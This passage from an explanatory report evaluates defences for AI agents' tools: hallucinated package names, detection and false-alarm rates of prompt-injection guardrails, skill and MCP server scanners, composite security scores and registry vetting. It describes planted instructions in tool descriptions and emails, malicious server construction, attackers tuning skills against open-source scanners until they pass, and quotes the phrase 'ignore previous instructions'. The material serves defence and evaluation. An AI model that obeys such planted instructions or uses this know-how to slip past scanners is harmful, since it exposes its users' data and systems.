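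Blankenstein and colleagues propose picking at random among the tools that can do the job. This would remove much of the reward for clever wording or a high position, but it wouldn't identify a malicious tool. If one of five suitable mail servers steals messages, an agent that picks at random will still choose it one time in five.

### Packages that don't exist

An attacker can sometimes get a package installed without faking popularity. Models that write code occasionally suggest packages that nobody has published, and an attacker can register one of those names and wait for someone to install it because they trust the model's suggestion.

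Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected nearly 200,000 answers to Python and JavaScript programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist when the model gave its answer. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's test, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between the two kinds of model had disappeared.

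Most invented names do no harm, because installing a package that doesn't exist fails. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. If those names came up as often as the other invented names, roughly four or five package mentions in 10,000 would lead to a package registered after a model invented its name. Not all such packages are malicious. An attacker could improve these odds by choosing names that models repeat. All five models invented 104 of the same names, although registry rules may block some of them.

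Churilov had accidentally left a list of invented package names public for six months, so he could check whether attackers would use it. Names on the list were registered no more often than names he had never published, and the data rule out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. However, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed, and someone published malware under another invented name after the experiment.

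## Test results as evidence that a guardrail works

A guardrail can have an honest author, clean code and thousands of users and still miss most attacks. Users soon notice when a mail server's search fails, but they see nothing when a guardrail lets a planted instruction through. Popularity is therefore even weaker evidence of quality for guardrails than for other tools. For guardrails, unlike most tool servers, developers can look at published test scores instead.

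### How a score is produced

A tester collects a set of inputs and labels each one as an attack or harmless. The guardrail typically scores each input from 0 to 1 for how much it resembles an attack, and flags the input if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

Many publications combine the results into a single F1 score:

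F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of attacks flagged, *FP* the number of harmless inputs flagged, and *FN* the number of attacks missed. A perfect guardrail scores 1.

A detector with a lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. At its default threshold of 0.5, an open detector from the security company Protect AI caught 85.8% of the attacks in the main test and flagged 21.6% of a separate set of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, such as explanations of security flaws. At a threshold of 0.002, it caught 91.3% of the attacks and flagged 32.2% of the difficult harmless prompts. Its F1 score on the main test rose from 0.90 to 0.93, so someone who compared only F1 scores would choose the lower threshold,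 which blocks more legitimate work.

The best detector that Shire and Kim trained themselves had an F1 score of 0.988 and flagged only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of harmless prompts about security and related subjects that came from public collections. The detector was highly confident about most of its mistakes, so no threshold brought the 31% rate down to 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

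The choice of test data can matter more than the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector that caught every attack built from templates it had not seen in training. On the company deepset's public dataset, which has human-written examples, that detector and Protect AI's each caught fewer than half of the attacks. deepset's detector caught 98.3%, but deepset had trained it on other examples from that dataset.

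Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this kind of familiarity helps. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained a classifier on 18 datasets, then retrained it repeatedly, leaving out one dataset each time. One dataset contained harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails in the test when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. A developer who installs a guardrail for a support mailbox is in the second situation, because the guardrail's author never had access to that mailbox.

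Each dataset has its own style, and a classifier can learn to recognise the style instead of the attack. In Fomin's collection, a program could identify an input's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 steps a day, of which 100 are hostile. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate checks every step. It raises 95 true alarms, and because 999,900 steps are harmless, it also raises 9,999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

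95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

An alarm is strong evidence that a step is hostile, with a likelihood ratio of 95. But the prior odds that a step is hostile are only 1 to 9,999, so by Bayes' rule the odds after an alarm are about 1 to 105.

Checking a day's alarms would take a person 168 hours at one minute each. Reviewers would probably soon approve flagged steps without looking, as Song and colleagues' participants did with permission requests. If the guardrail blocks flagged steps automatically, false alarms interrupt legitimate work instead. If errors are independent, a harmless task of 30 steps has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of at least one false alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. The same problem affects scanners that look for rare malicious tools.

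Test sets rarely contain so few attacks. TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, a comparison by a company that sells a gateway for AI models, used 400 samples per task, about half of them harmful. On such a test, the guardrail in the example would raise 190 true alarms and 2 false ones, for an F1 score of 0.97. On the million steps in the example, its F1 score would be 0.02.

*StepShield* (2026) tested detectors of agent misbehavior on a set in which 8.1% of the cases were bad, and reports what share of each detector's alarms were real. A language model caught 95.4% of the bad cases with a 5.6% false positive rate, so about 60% of its alarms were real. A detector based on fixed patterns caught 86%, but its false positive rate was 78%, so only 9% of its alarms were real. *StepShield* treats 8.1% as a realistic rate, but if only 1 case in 10,000 were bad, only 0.17% of the language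 model's alarms would be real.

### What outside comparisons found

The broadest recent comparison is *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which tested 33 systems from 17 developers. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the work. For prompt injection, they used two public datasets with 2,228 prompts, 1,766 of them harmless.

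Lakera Guard, a commercial service, had the highest detection rate at 95.6% but flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard, an open detector, caught 92.1% and flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. General-purpose models acting as guardrails caught at most 69.2%, but the researchers had asked them to look for harmful requests, not for planted instructions.

The table compares these results with those of the two other studies. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate. Prompt Guard and Llama Guard are open guardrails from Meta, and Llama Guard is designed mainly to recognise harmful content.

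| Guardrail | Waibl and colleagues | Shire and Kim | Fomin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.6%, 14.4% | – | – |
| PIGuard | 92.1%, 0.3% | – | – |
| Protect AI's detector | – | 85.8%, 21.6% | 8%, 4.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | about 58%, under 0.5% | 36.9%, 15.2% | 37.3%, 0.4% |
| Llama Guard | – | 42.0%, 18.0% | 27.4%, 3.0% |

The columns aren't directly comparable because the false positive rates from Shire and Kim are for the deliberately difficult prompts, while Fomin's detection rates are for instructions hidden in outside material such as emails and documents. These attacks are the mail agent's main risk, and each of the three guardrails in Fomin's column caught less than 40% of them. Fomin's own classifier caught 66.7%, with a 6.8% false positive rate, but it needs access to a model's internal workings, and Fomin's employer has a commercial interest in agent security. In the same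 study, deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks overall, but it also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

Results also depend on what the tester counts as harmless. Waibl and colleagues ran a separate test on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety rules. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of them but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. These included innocent requests that the researchers had put into the form of a jailbreak. A company that wants to block every prompt in that form would consider many of those flags correct.

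A third test covered plainly harmful requests, such as asking for help with violence. Alibaba's open Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1%, Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and Microsoft's Azure service caught 52.9% in a single run. The Azure service caught at least 90% of hate speech, sexual content and self-harm requests, but only 7% of requests about cyberattacks. Its average therefore depends heavily on which categories the tester includes.

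These results update *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), an earlier study in the same project. It found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed specialised commercial systems and that none of the five commercial systems it tested was good enough for high-stakes use. By 2026, the best specialised systems matched general models on plainly harmful requests and were several times faster.

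Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers filters built into three cloud platforms, which it doesn't name. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. It ran the tests before 10 March 2025, with every filter at its strictest setting, on 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. These are the numbers that the input filters blocked:

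| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions. The strictest setting can evidently differ greatly between platforms.

### Developers' own figures

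Outsiders often can't check a developer's figures. Shire and Kim note that the published descriptions of Protect AI's detector and another open detector report results on private test sets. Vendors also run comparisons that include their own products. Waibl and colleagues point out that the company Guardrails AI publishes an index of 24 systems in which its own products lead most categories.

Some vendors are more careful. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own guardrail, marks self-evaluated scores as upper bounds. It also compares the product with Lakera Guard at equal false positive rates on most datasets, so neither product can look better just by using a lower threshold.

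Both the developer of Qwen3Guard and outside testers have published test results for it. The developer's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 8-billion-parameter version an average F1 score of 90.0 out of 100 on seven English benchmarks for classifying prompts. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats borderline content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. For each benchmark, the average uses whichever mode scored higher. The strict mode alone averages 86.2. A buyer can't choose the better mode this way because real inputs arrive without labels.

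The 94.9% detection rate that Waibl and colleagues measured supports the developer's account, but other tests had much worse results. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guardrails at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Qwen3Guard had the highest overall accuracy, but it correctly classified only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study, compared with 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets. *UniGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guardrail, reports an F1 score of about 8 out of 100 for a smaller version of Qwen3Guard on ATBench, a test based on records of agents' actions.

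Some of the accuracy drops that Young reports come from a change in the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guardrail that flags very little scores better on the public set. The accuracy of the larger Llama Guard 3 fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught about 21% to 22% of the public attacks and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its detection rate didn't clearly drop. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives a fall from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so the mix doesn't explain its result.

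Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on some of the public prompts, but Young couldn't confirm this. The new prompts were also harder because many had a plausible professional purpose, whereas Waibl and colleagues used only clearly harmful or clearly harmless requests. Both results can therefore be right, and a buyer needs to know which kind of request the guardrail will receive.

Newly written test data can also favour one product by accident. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their harmful prompts with a version of a Mistral model. At first, a small Mistral model used as a guardrail caught about 97% of all the harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase the generated prompts, the Mistral guardrail's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

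### What to measure in a trial

A developer can learn more from a trial on their own data than from any of these scores. For the mail agent, the harmless test cases could be several weeks of real support messages and the agent's normal tool calls. The company ML6 compared four commercial guardrails on 80,000 Dutch prompts, and the best, Cisco AI Defense, had an F1 score of 0.845. ML6 advises companies to test guardrails in the languages and subject areas where they will use them.

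The harmless test data should include some messages that look suspicious. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one word common in attacks raised refusals of harmless inputs by 40% to 50%. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guardrail wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts containing one such word and 10.6% of those containing three. Customers who write about passwords or security problems could easily trigger the same mistakes.

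The trial should also include legitimate but sensitive actions, such as sending a file to a colleague. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that 134 of its guardrail's 307 false positives (43.6%) were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

The developer should test the guardrail on text in the same form as it will receive in use, including any documents the agent retrieves. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents to a request changed guardrails' verdicts in 3% to 24% of cases. The developer should test with attacks the vendor hasn't seen and record the detection rate for each type of attack. If the developer adjusts the threshold, they should use one set of examples to adjust it and another to measure the results.

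The trial should also measure these things:

- **Delay.** In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), general-purpose models took 1.5 to 5.9 seconds to check a prompt. This would add between 45 seconds and 3 minutes to a task of 30 steps. Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.03 seconds per prompt in the tests by Waibl and colleagues.
- **Missing verdicts.** In the same tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave no usable verdict on 27% of the jailbreak prompts. The researchers left these out of its detection rate, but a real agent has to either stop or continue without a verdict.
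- **Completed tasks.** *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested three guardrails in LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents. Their false positive rate was only 0.5%, but they recovered just 19.9% of the agents' failures.

Setting a minimum standard for each measure is better than averaging the results. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, combined protection, delay, memory use and false positives into one score. Prompt Guard ranked first on that score despite signs that its detection was weak.

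### How many examples a trial needs

A guardrail that catches every attack in a small trial may still miss many in use. Suppose it misses a share *p* of all attacks of the kind tested. The chance that it catches all *n* attacks in the trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the guardrail catches all 60 attacks in a trial, its true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below about 1% takes 300 attacks with no misses. If the guardrail misses one attack, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and meeting the same 1% standard takes about 470 attacks.

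The rule also applies to false positives. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0.42% for its own guardrail, based on one mistake in 238 harmless items. The upper bound is 4.7/238, or about 2%. Over a million harmless steps a day, the reported rate would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and the upper bound would produce about 20,000.

In the earlier example, half of the alarms would be real if the false positive rate were 1 in 10,500. To show that the rate is below that level, a developer would need about 31,500 harmless inputs with no false alarms. The developer can limit the work by running the guardrail on stored messages and reading only the ones it flags.

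These bounds assume that the examples are independent and resemble what the guardrail will face. Three hundred rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than 300 different attacks. Determined attackers can also push the detection rate below the rate measured on a fixed set of examples. The result applies only to the version and settings tested, so the developer should keep the examples private and run them again after each update.

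## Security scanners and composite scores

A developer can test a guardrail by sending it attacks, but a dishonest mail server can behave perfectly during a trial and steal messages later. Finding hidden behaviour usually requires reading the code. Scanners do some of this reading automatically, and several registries show the results beside each tool. The best scanners catch most known malicious skills, but many scanners flag large numbers of harmless tools. A clean result can also mean that nobody examined the code.

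### How scanners examine a tool

Suppose the mail server has a search tool that inserts the search term into a command and runs it on the developer's machine. Anyone who controls the search term can add a second command. Scanners look for flaws like this in four main ways.

The simplest scanning method is to compare files with a list of suspicious patterns, such as code that runs commands, or the words "ignore" and "instructions" close together. This method also flags safe commands, because a pattern match can't show whether an outsider controls the command. It misses any attack that doesn't match a pattern.

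Data-flow analysis traces where values come from and where they go. It would report the search tool only if the search term could reach the command. Like other code analysis, it doesn't cover tool descriptions.

A third method is to give the files to a language model, which can assess plain English as well as code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. The model first collects information about the project. It then compares what the code does with what the description promises, and finally reviews its own findings and drops any that seem mistaken. In the paper's tests, each scan took about two to four and a half minutes per skill and cost up to $0.55. Most of the scanners that ran without a model finished in four seconds or less.

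The fourth method is to run the server and attack it. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a scanner that finds possible flaws by data-flow analysis, then starts the server and tries to exploit them. A successful attack is strong evidence that a flaw is real. The process took about 15 minutes per server on average.

*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to examine it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Anyone who uses such a scanner should run it in a sandbox.

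### When nearly every server gets a flag

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of existing scanners on 64,611 different MCP servers. The scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners' results were also inconsistent with each other.

A flag that almost every server gets reveals very little about any one of them. By Bayes' rule,

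P(bad | flag) = P(flag | bad) × P(bad) / P(flag).

P(flag | bad), the chance that a bad server gets a flag, can't be more than 1. Therefore

P(bad | flag) ≤ P(bad) / 0.9689 ≈ 1.03 × P(bad).

"Bad" can mean whatever the developer is worried about. For example, if 5% of servers are dishonest, at most 5.16% of flagged servers are dishonest, even if the scanner flags every dishonest one.

A flagged server can be less likely to be dishonest than an unflagged one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 servers are dishonest, and a scanner flags 969 servers, including 45 of the dishonest ones. About 4.6% of the flagged servers are dishonest, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones (5 of 31).

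The limit of 1.03 applies only to the fact that a server was flagged. A specific finding, such as a search term that reaches a command, may be much rarer and more informative. If the 96.89% counts every server that at least one scanner flagged, a flag from a particular scanner could also be more informative.

A scanner's flag can multiply the probability that a tool is malicious by at most 1 divided by the share of tools the scanner flags. Yang and colleagues collected scan reports for about 84,000 skills on ClawHub. NVIDIA's SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them, so its warning can multiply that probability by at most 2.2. AI-Infra-Guard reported a high-risk problem in 28.0%, so its limit is 3.6.

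### What "risky" means

A scanner may flag a tool because it contains an honest mistake, because it can do something powerful such as delete files, or because its author means harm. Yang and colleagues separate these cases by asking whether a skill's author intends to compromise the user and whether the skill could cause damage. They call a skill "malicious" only if its author has that intent. A skill that has a legitimate purpose but could still do damage is "risky", and one whose purpose they can't determine is "suspicious".

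An earlier study examined 98,380 public skills and labelled 157 of them malicious. Yang and colleagues reviewed those 157 and confirmed that 95 were malicious, or about 1 in 1,000 of the skills examined. At that rate, at most 1 in 460 of the skills that SkillSpector advises against would be malicious.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, describes SkillSpector's findings as advisory signals, "not accusations". It compares scanner results with the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the review rated suspicious, but only 14 of the 206 rated malicious. VirusTotal, a service that combines about 70 antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206.

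SkillSpector flagged at least 28% of all 67,453 skills but only 7% of the malicious ones, so in this data the skills it flagged were less likely than average to receive a malicious verdict. But the review used the scanners' results, so its verdicts aren't an independent test of the scanners.

### How well scanners find honest mistakes

In *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026), Zha, Li and colleagues compared their own scanner, SCAN-MCP, with four alternatives on the same 100 servers. They tried to reproduce every reported flaw in a sandbox.

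| Scanner | Reports | Reproduced | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep (pattern rules) | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A language model alone | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Cisco's scanner only checked whether each tool did what its description said, so it had little chance of finding the other flaws. The researchers couldn't reproduce some reports because the server needed an account or service they didn't have, so some of those reports may still be correct. The study assumes that servers are honest but may contain mistakes, so it doesn't measure how well any scanner finds malicious servers.

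A scanner can have a high share of correct reports and still miss many flaws. SCAN-MCP found only 27 of the 70 real single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found, though it also found 78 that AI-Infra-Guard missed. SCAN-MCP's filters also discard reports of real flaws. Without the filters, it produced 519 reports, and the researchers reproduced 168 of them.

Nineteen of SCAN-MCP's confirmed flaws involved more than one tool. In one example, a server has one tool that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, and another that writes files. An attacker can write a blocked command into a file, then use the first tool to run the file. A scanner that examines each tool separately can miss this. SCAN-MCP looks for such combinations within one server. But the mail agent may use several servers by different authors, and scanning each server alone wouldn't reveal dangerous combinations between them.

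Other researchers have found similar error rates in their own scanners. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 56% of the findings in a hand-checked sample were correct. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, a language model reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in MCP servers. The company removed the obvious mistakes and gave a random sample of 2,287 of the remaining reports to a different model, which agreed with only 438 (19%).

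### How well scanners find malicious tools

Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that assembles malicious servers from ready-made parts. They used it to produce 120 servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack, and ran two scanners on them. One of them, mcp-scan, caught four servers, all of which had hidden instructions in their tool descriptions. It mainly checks those descriptions, so it had little chance of catching most of the attacks.

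AI-Infra-Guard did much better, catching more than half. It found all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but none of the ten that used a misleading name or description for the server as a whole. The test included no harmless servers, so it didn't measure how often either scanner raises false alarms. The test dates from 2025, and both scanners may have changed since.

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. These are some of the results, with the name of the language model where the scanner used one:

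| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own pattern rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security (pattern rules) | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, no model | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, no model | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% |
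| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Overall, skill-vetter was the most accurate. It is a skill that tells a coding agent how to review other skills. None of the marketplaces in the study used it.

If a marketplace ran skill-vetter on 100,000 skills, 100 of them malicious, the scanner would flag 93 malicious skills and about 6,300 harmless ones, so only about 1.5% of flagged skills would be malicious. A clean result would be more useful. Only 7 of the roughly 93,600 unflagged skills would be malicious, or about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan.

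But this assumes that attackers don't prepare for the scanner. All six scanners are open source, so an attacker can run them privately and revise a skill until it passes. Passing takes honest authors almost no effort, and if it takes dishonest ones only slightly more, a clean result fails Spence's test. A skill can also change after it has passed.

Many false alarms occurred because scanners treated sensitive actions as malicious without checking their purpose. For example, a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its password to the phone service that had issued it. Scanners that use a model often made the opposite mistake. Across three models, skill-vetter missed malicious skills 177 times, and in 151 of those cases it had detected the threat but dismissed it.

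### Why test results vary

In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's skill-scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones when run without a model. With a model, it caught slightly fewer malicious skills and flagged 40 harmless ones. These results are quite different from those of Yang and colleagues, who found that a model greatly improved the scanner's performance.

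Part of the reason is that the two studies turned findings into verdicts differently. Yang and colleagues counted a skill as blocked if it had a finding of high or critical severity. The other study counted alerts for the scanner version without a model and used the scanner's own verdict for the version with one. "Passed the Cisco scanner" therefore has no fixed meaning unless the registry states how it decides what passes.

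A scanner's score also depends on the skills used to test it. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), the ranking of scanners on real malicious skills was almost the reverse of their ranking on the full collection, most of which researchers had generated. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but these were also generated, and the paper acknowledges that real skills would be a harder test. Its scanner combines pattern matching with information-flow analysis, but pattern matching alone detected every malicious skill the scanner caught.

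### When scanners disagree

Combining scanners may not solve these problems, because their results often conflict. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared the three scanners that ClawHub displayed: VirusTotal, a pattern-based scanner and one that uses a language model. Their results differed for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446.

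The scanners inspect different things, so their results can differ even when all of them work properly. Antivirus engines look mainly for known malware in files, while a model can flag an instruction written in English. Installing only skills that all three scanners pass would exclude 39% of these skills, while rejecting only those that all three flag would exclude less than 1%.

Xiong and Zhang also asked two people to judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The judges flagged any skill they thought deserved human review, a much broader category than malicious skills. The model-based scanner caught 61% of the skills they flagged, VirusTotal 25% and the pattern-based scanner 22%. The judges flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. The sample came from only 276 skills whose exact files the researchers could recover, so these rates may not hold for all of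 ClawHub.

More context can remove many false alarms. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them. A skill that uploads files looks less suspicious if it belongs to an established file-hosting project. Of 2,887 flagged combinations of skill and project, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

This doesn't prove that the other 2,872 were harmless. The method gives credit for a project's age, size and popularity, so an attacker who takes over an established project would look trustworthy. The researchers found seven abandoned projects that attackers could have taken over, affecting 121 skills.

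### Scanning security tools

Security tools are particularly hard to scan accurately because they contain examples of the attacks they detect. A guardrail's test files may include hundreds of malicious instructions, which a pattern-based scanner can't distinguish from a real attack on the user.

SpiderRating, which operates one such scanner, reports on its errors in *We scanned 15,000 MCP servers. Here's where our scanner breaks down*. In servers with a security theme, 55.5% of the manually checked findings were wrong, compared with 27.0% in other servers. The security-themed servers had slightly fewer real flaws per server. The scanner reported 146 problems in Cisco's mcp-scanner, and only one was real.

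One project, Cisco's scanner, accounts for most of the difference. The security-themed group had 226 wrong findings and 181 correct ones, so 56% were wrong. Without Cisco's scanner, it would have 81 wrong and 180 correct, or 31% wrong. The problem may therefore be severe for tools that contain many attack patterns and small for the rest.

Workloft's *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (2026) describes the same problem at a small company that ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. SkillSpector reported 276 high- or critical-severity problems. Staff read all of them and found 269 false alarms and nothing malicious. Some false alarms came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to tell the agent not to obey it. Others came from the company's own security code, which contained the password patterns it was meant to block.

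SpiderRating now lowers its confidence in a finding if the project is a security tool and the finding matches the tool's purpose. This should reduce false alarms, but it could also help an attacker who disguises malware as a security tool.

SpiderRating's accuracy also varies greatly by type of finding. People confirmed 76% of its findings about access to files outside the permitted folder and 66% of those about database commands, but only 1.2% of those about planted instructions and 0.5% of those about stolen data. The scanner is therefore much better at finding careless mistakes than signs of a dishonest author.

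### "Nothing found" and "never examined"

A scanner can find a problem, find nothing, or never examine the code. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, points out that dashboards often show the last two in the same green. Schipper runs MCP Observatory, a site that had indexed 74,101 servers by 6 September 2026 and analysed the source code of 66,212. The site labels 1,944 servers "insufficient evidence" because it never analysed their code, though they would otherwise have received an A or B.

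A scanner can also examine a server without checking for the relevant problem. Schipper's permission check found nothing to flag in 82% of the servers whose tools it had recorded. The check looks for keywords, so this result mostly shows that the keywords were absent.

In their study, Koc and colleagues grouped missing, outdated and failed scans with clean ones, so SkillSpector may never have successfully scanned some of the malicious skills it didn't flag. Cisco's skill-scanner makes the opposite error by treating incomplete coverage as a high-severity problem, which led it to block harmless skills in tests by Yang and colleagues.

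Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries keep "unknown" separate from "clean" and show which version each scan covered. The version matters because the servers in Schipper's index together averaged 3,657 releases a day, and 20,417 of the site's grades were out of date. A developer who sees a good grade should look for the scan date, the version and a statement that the scanner read the source code.

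### OpenSSF Scorecard

Some services combine many checks into one score. The best known for open-source software is Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched in November 2020. It mostly checks how a project is run, including whether it requires code review, uses automated tests and keeps its dependencies up to date.

According to *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), the tool then gave each of 18 practices a score from 0 to 10 and a weight based on risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The overall score is the weighted average

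*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score for practice *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight.

Scorecard's overall score is a weighted average, so it can hide a serious failure. Suppose a project scores 0 on one critical practice (weight 10) and 10 on three high-risk ones (weight 7.5 each). Its overall score is 225/32.5, or about 6.9. According to *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022), Scorecard records an inconclusive check as −1 and leaves it out of the average. If the critical check were inconclusive, the same project would score 225/22.5 = 10. Developers should therefore read the individual results.

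The 2022 study also found that each extra point in a project's overall score was associated with about half a known vulnerability more, according to Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*. The suggested explanation is that projects with better practices are also more popular, so more people look for flaws in them. For example, researchers might have found 8 of the 10 flaws in a popular project but only 3 of the 30 in an obscure one. The obscure project would look safer even though it has more flaws left to exploit.

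So this result doesn't show that good practices cause vulnerabilities, but it also doesn't support using a high score as evidence of fewer flaws. A high score is weak evidence of honesty too, because dishonest authors can follow the same practices.

### Choosing the weights

Albrecht and Reitmann propose another composite score, the Dependency Confidence Index. It combines nine factors, including security, code quality, documentation and reputation, into a number from 0 to 1. They set the weights by surveying ten software developers about how important each factor was.

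The main problem with the weights is that they reflect what developers consider important, and nobody has shown that these factors predict which packages will cause harm. Ten people are also too few to represent developers in general, but a larger survey would solve only this second problem.

Albrecht and Reitmann tested the index on 92 popular Python packages and found a correlation of 0.396 with Scorecard, so one score accounts for about 16% of the variation in the other. Some agreement was likely because the index uses Scorecard data. Repeating the calculation gave identical results, but this shows only that the program is consistent. The test didn't compare safe packages with harmful ones. Albrecht and Reitmann warn against reading the index as a probability of safety and recommend looking at the separate factors.

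A skill can have a serious finding and still pass on its total score, as Workloft's trial shows. The company planted ten malicious skills and ran SkillSpector without a model. By default, SkillSpector rejects a skill only if its total risk score is above 50, which would have let four of the ten through. A rule that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine, but it would also have blocked 41 of the company's 107 harmless items. Workloft therefore treats a block as a request for human review.

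### Repository badges

Maintainers often display test results and scores as badges, which are small images at the top of a project's page. *Adding sparkle to social coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), a study of badges on npm, found that those for build status, test coverage and up-to-date dependencies were mostly reliable signs of the qualities they advertised. Packages with these badges tended to have more tests and fresher dependencies.

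This fits Spence's theory. Unlike a badge that only states an intention, a badge that reports live test coverage takes more work for a poorly tested project to earn than for a well-tested one. Even a live badge may measure something easy to achieve, since a project with a single trivial test can show that all its tests pass.

The study looked at ordinary packages whose authors had little reason to cheat, so its results may not carry over to authors who want to spread malware. An author can copy the image of a good grade or link to another project's results. Before relying on a badge, a developer should follow its link and check that the results come from the named service and cover the version they plan to install.

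## Vetting by tool registries and skill marketplaces

A developer who finds a mail server on a registry's website may assume that someone checked it first. Many registries do some vetting, meaning checks before or after they list a tool, but the checks vary widely. There are four common arrangements:

| Type of listing | What the operator does | What a listing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Open index | Accepts a name and a link to code elsewhere | Somebody submitted the link |
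| Name-checking registry | Checks that the author controls an account or domain | Who published the entry |
| Scanned marketplace | Runs scanners on the tool | The scanners found nothing that the operator blocks |
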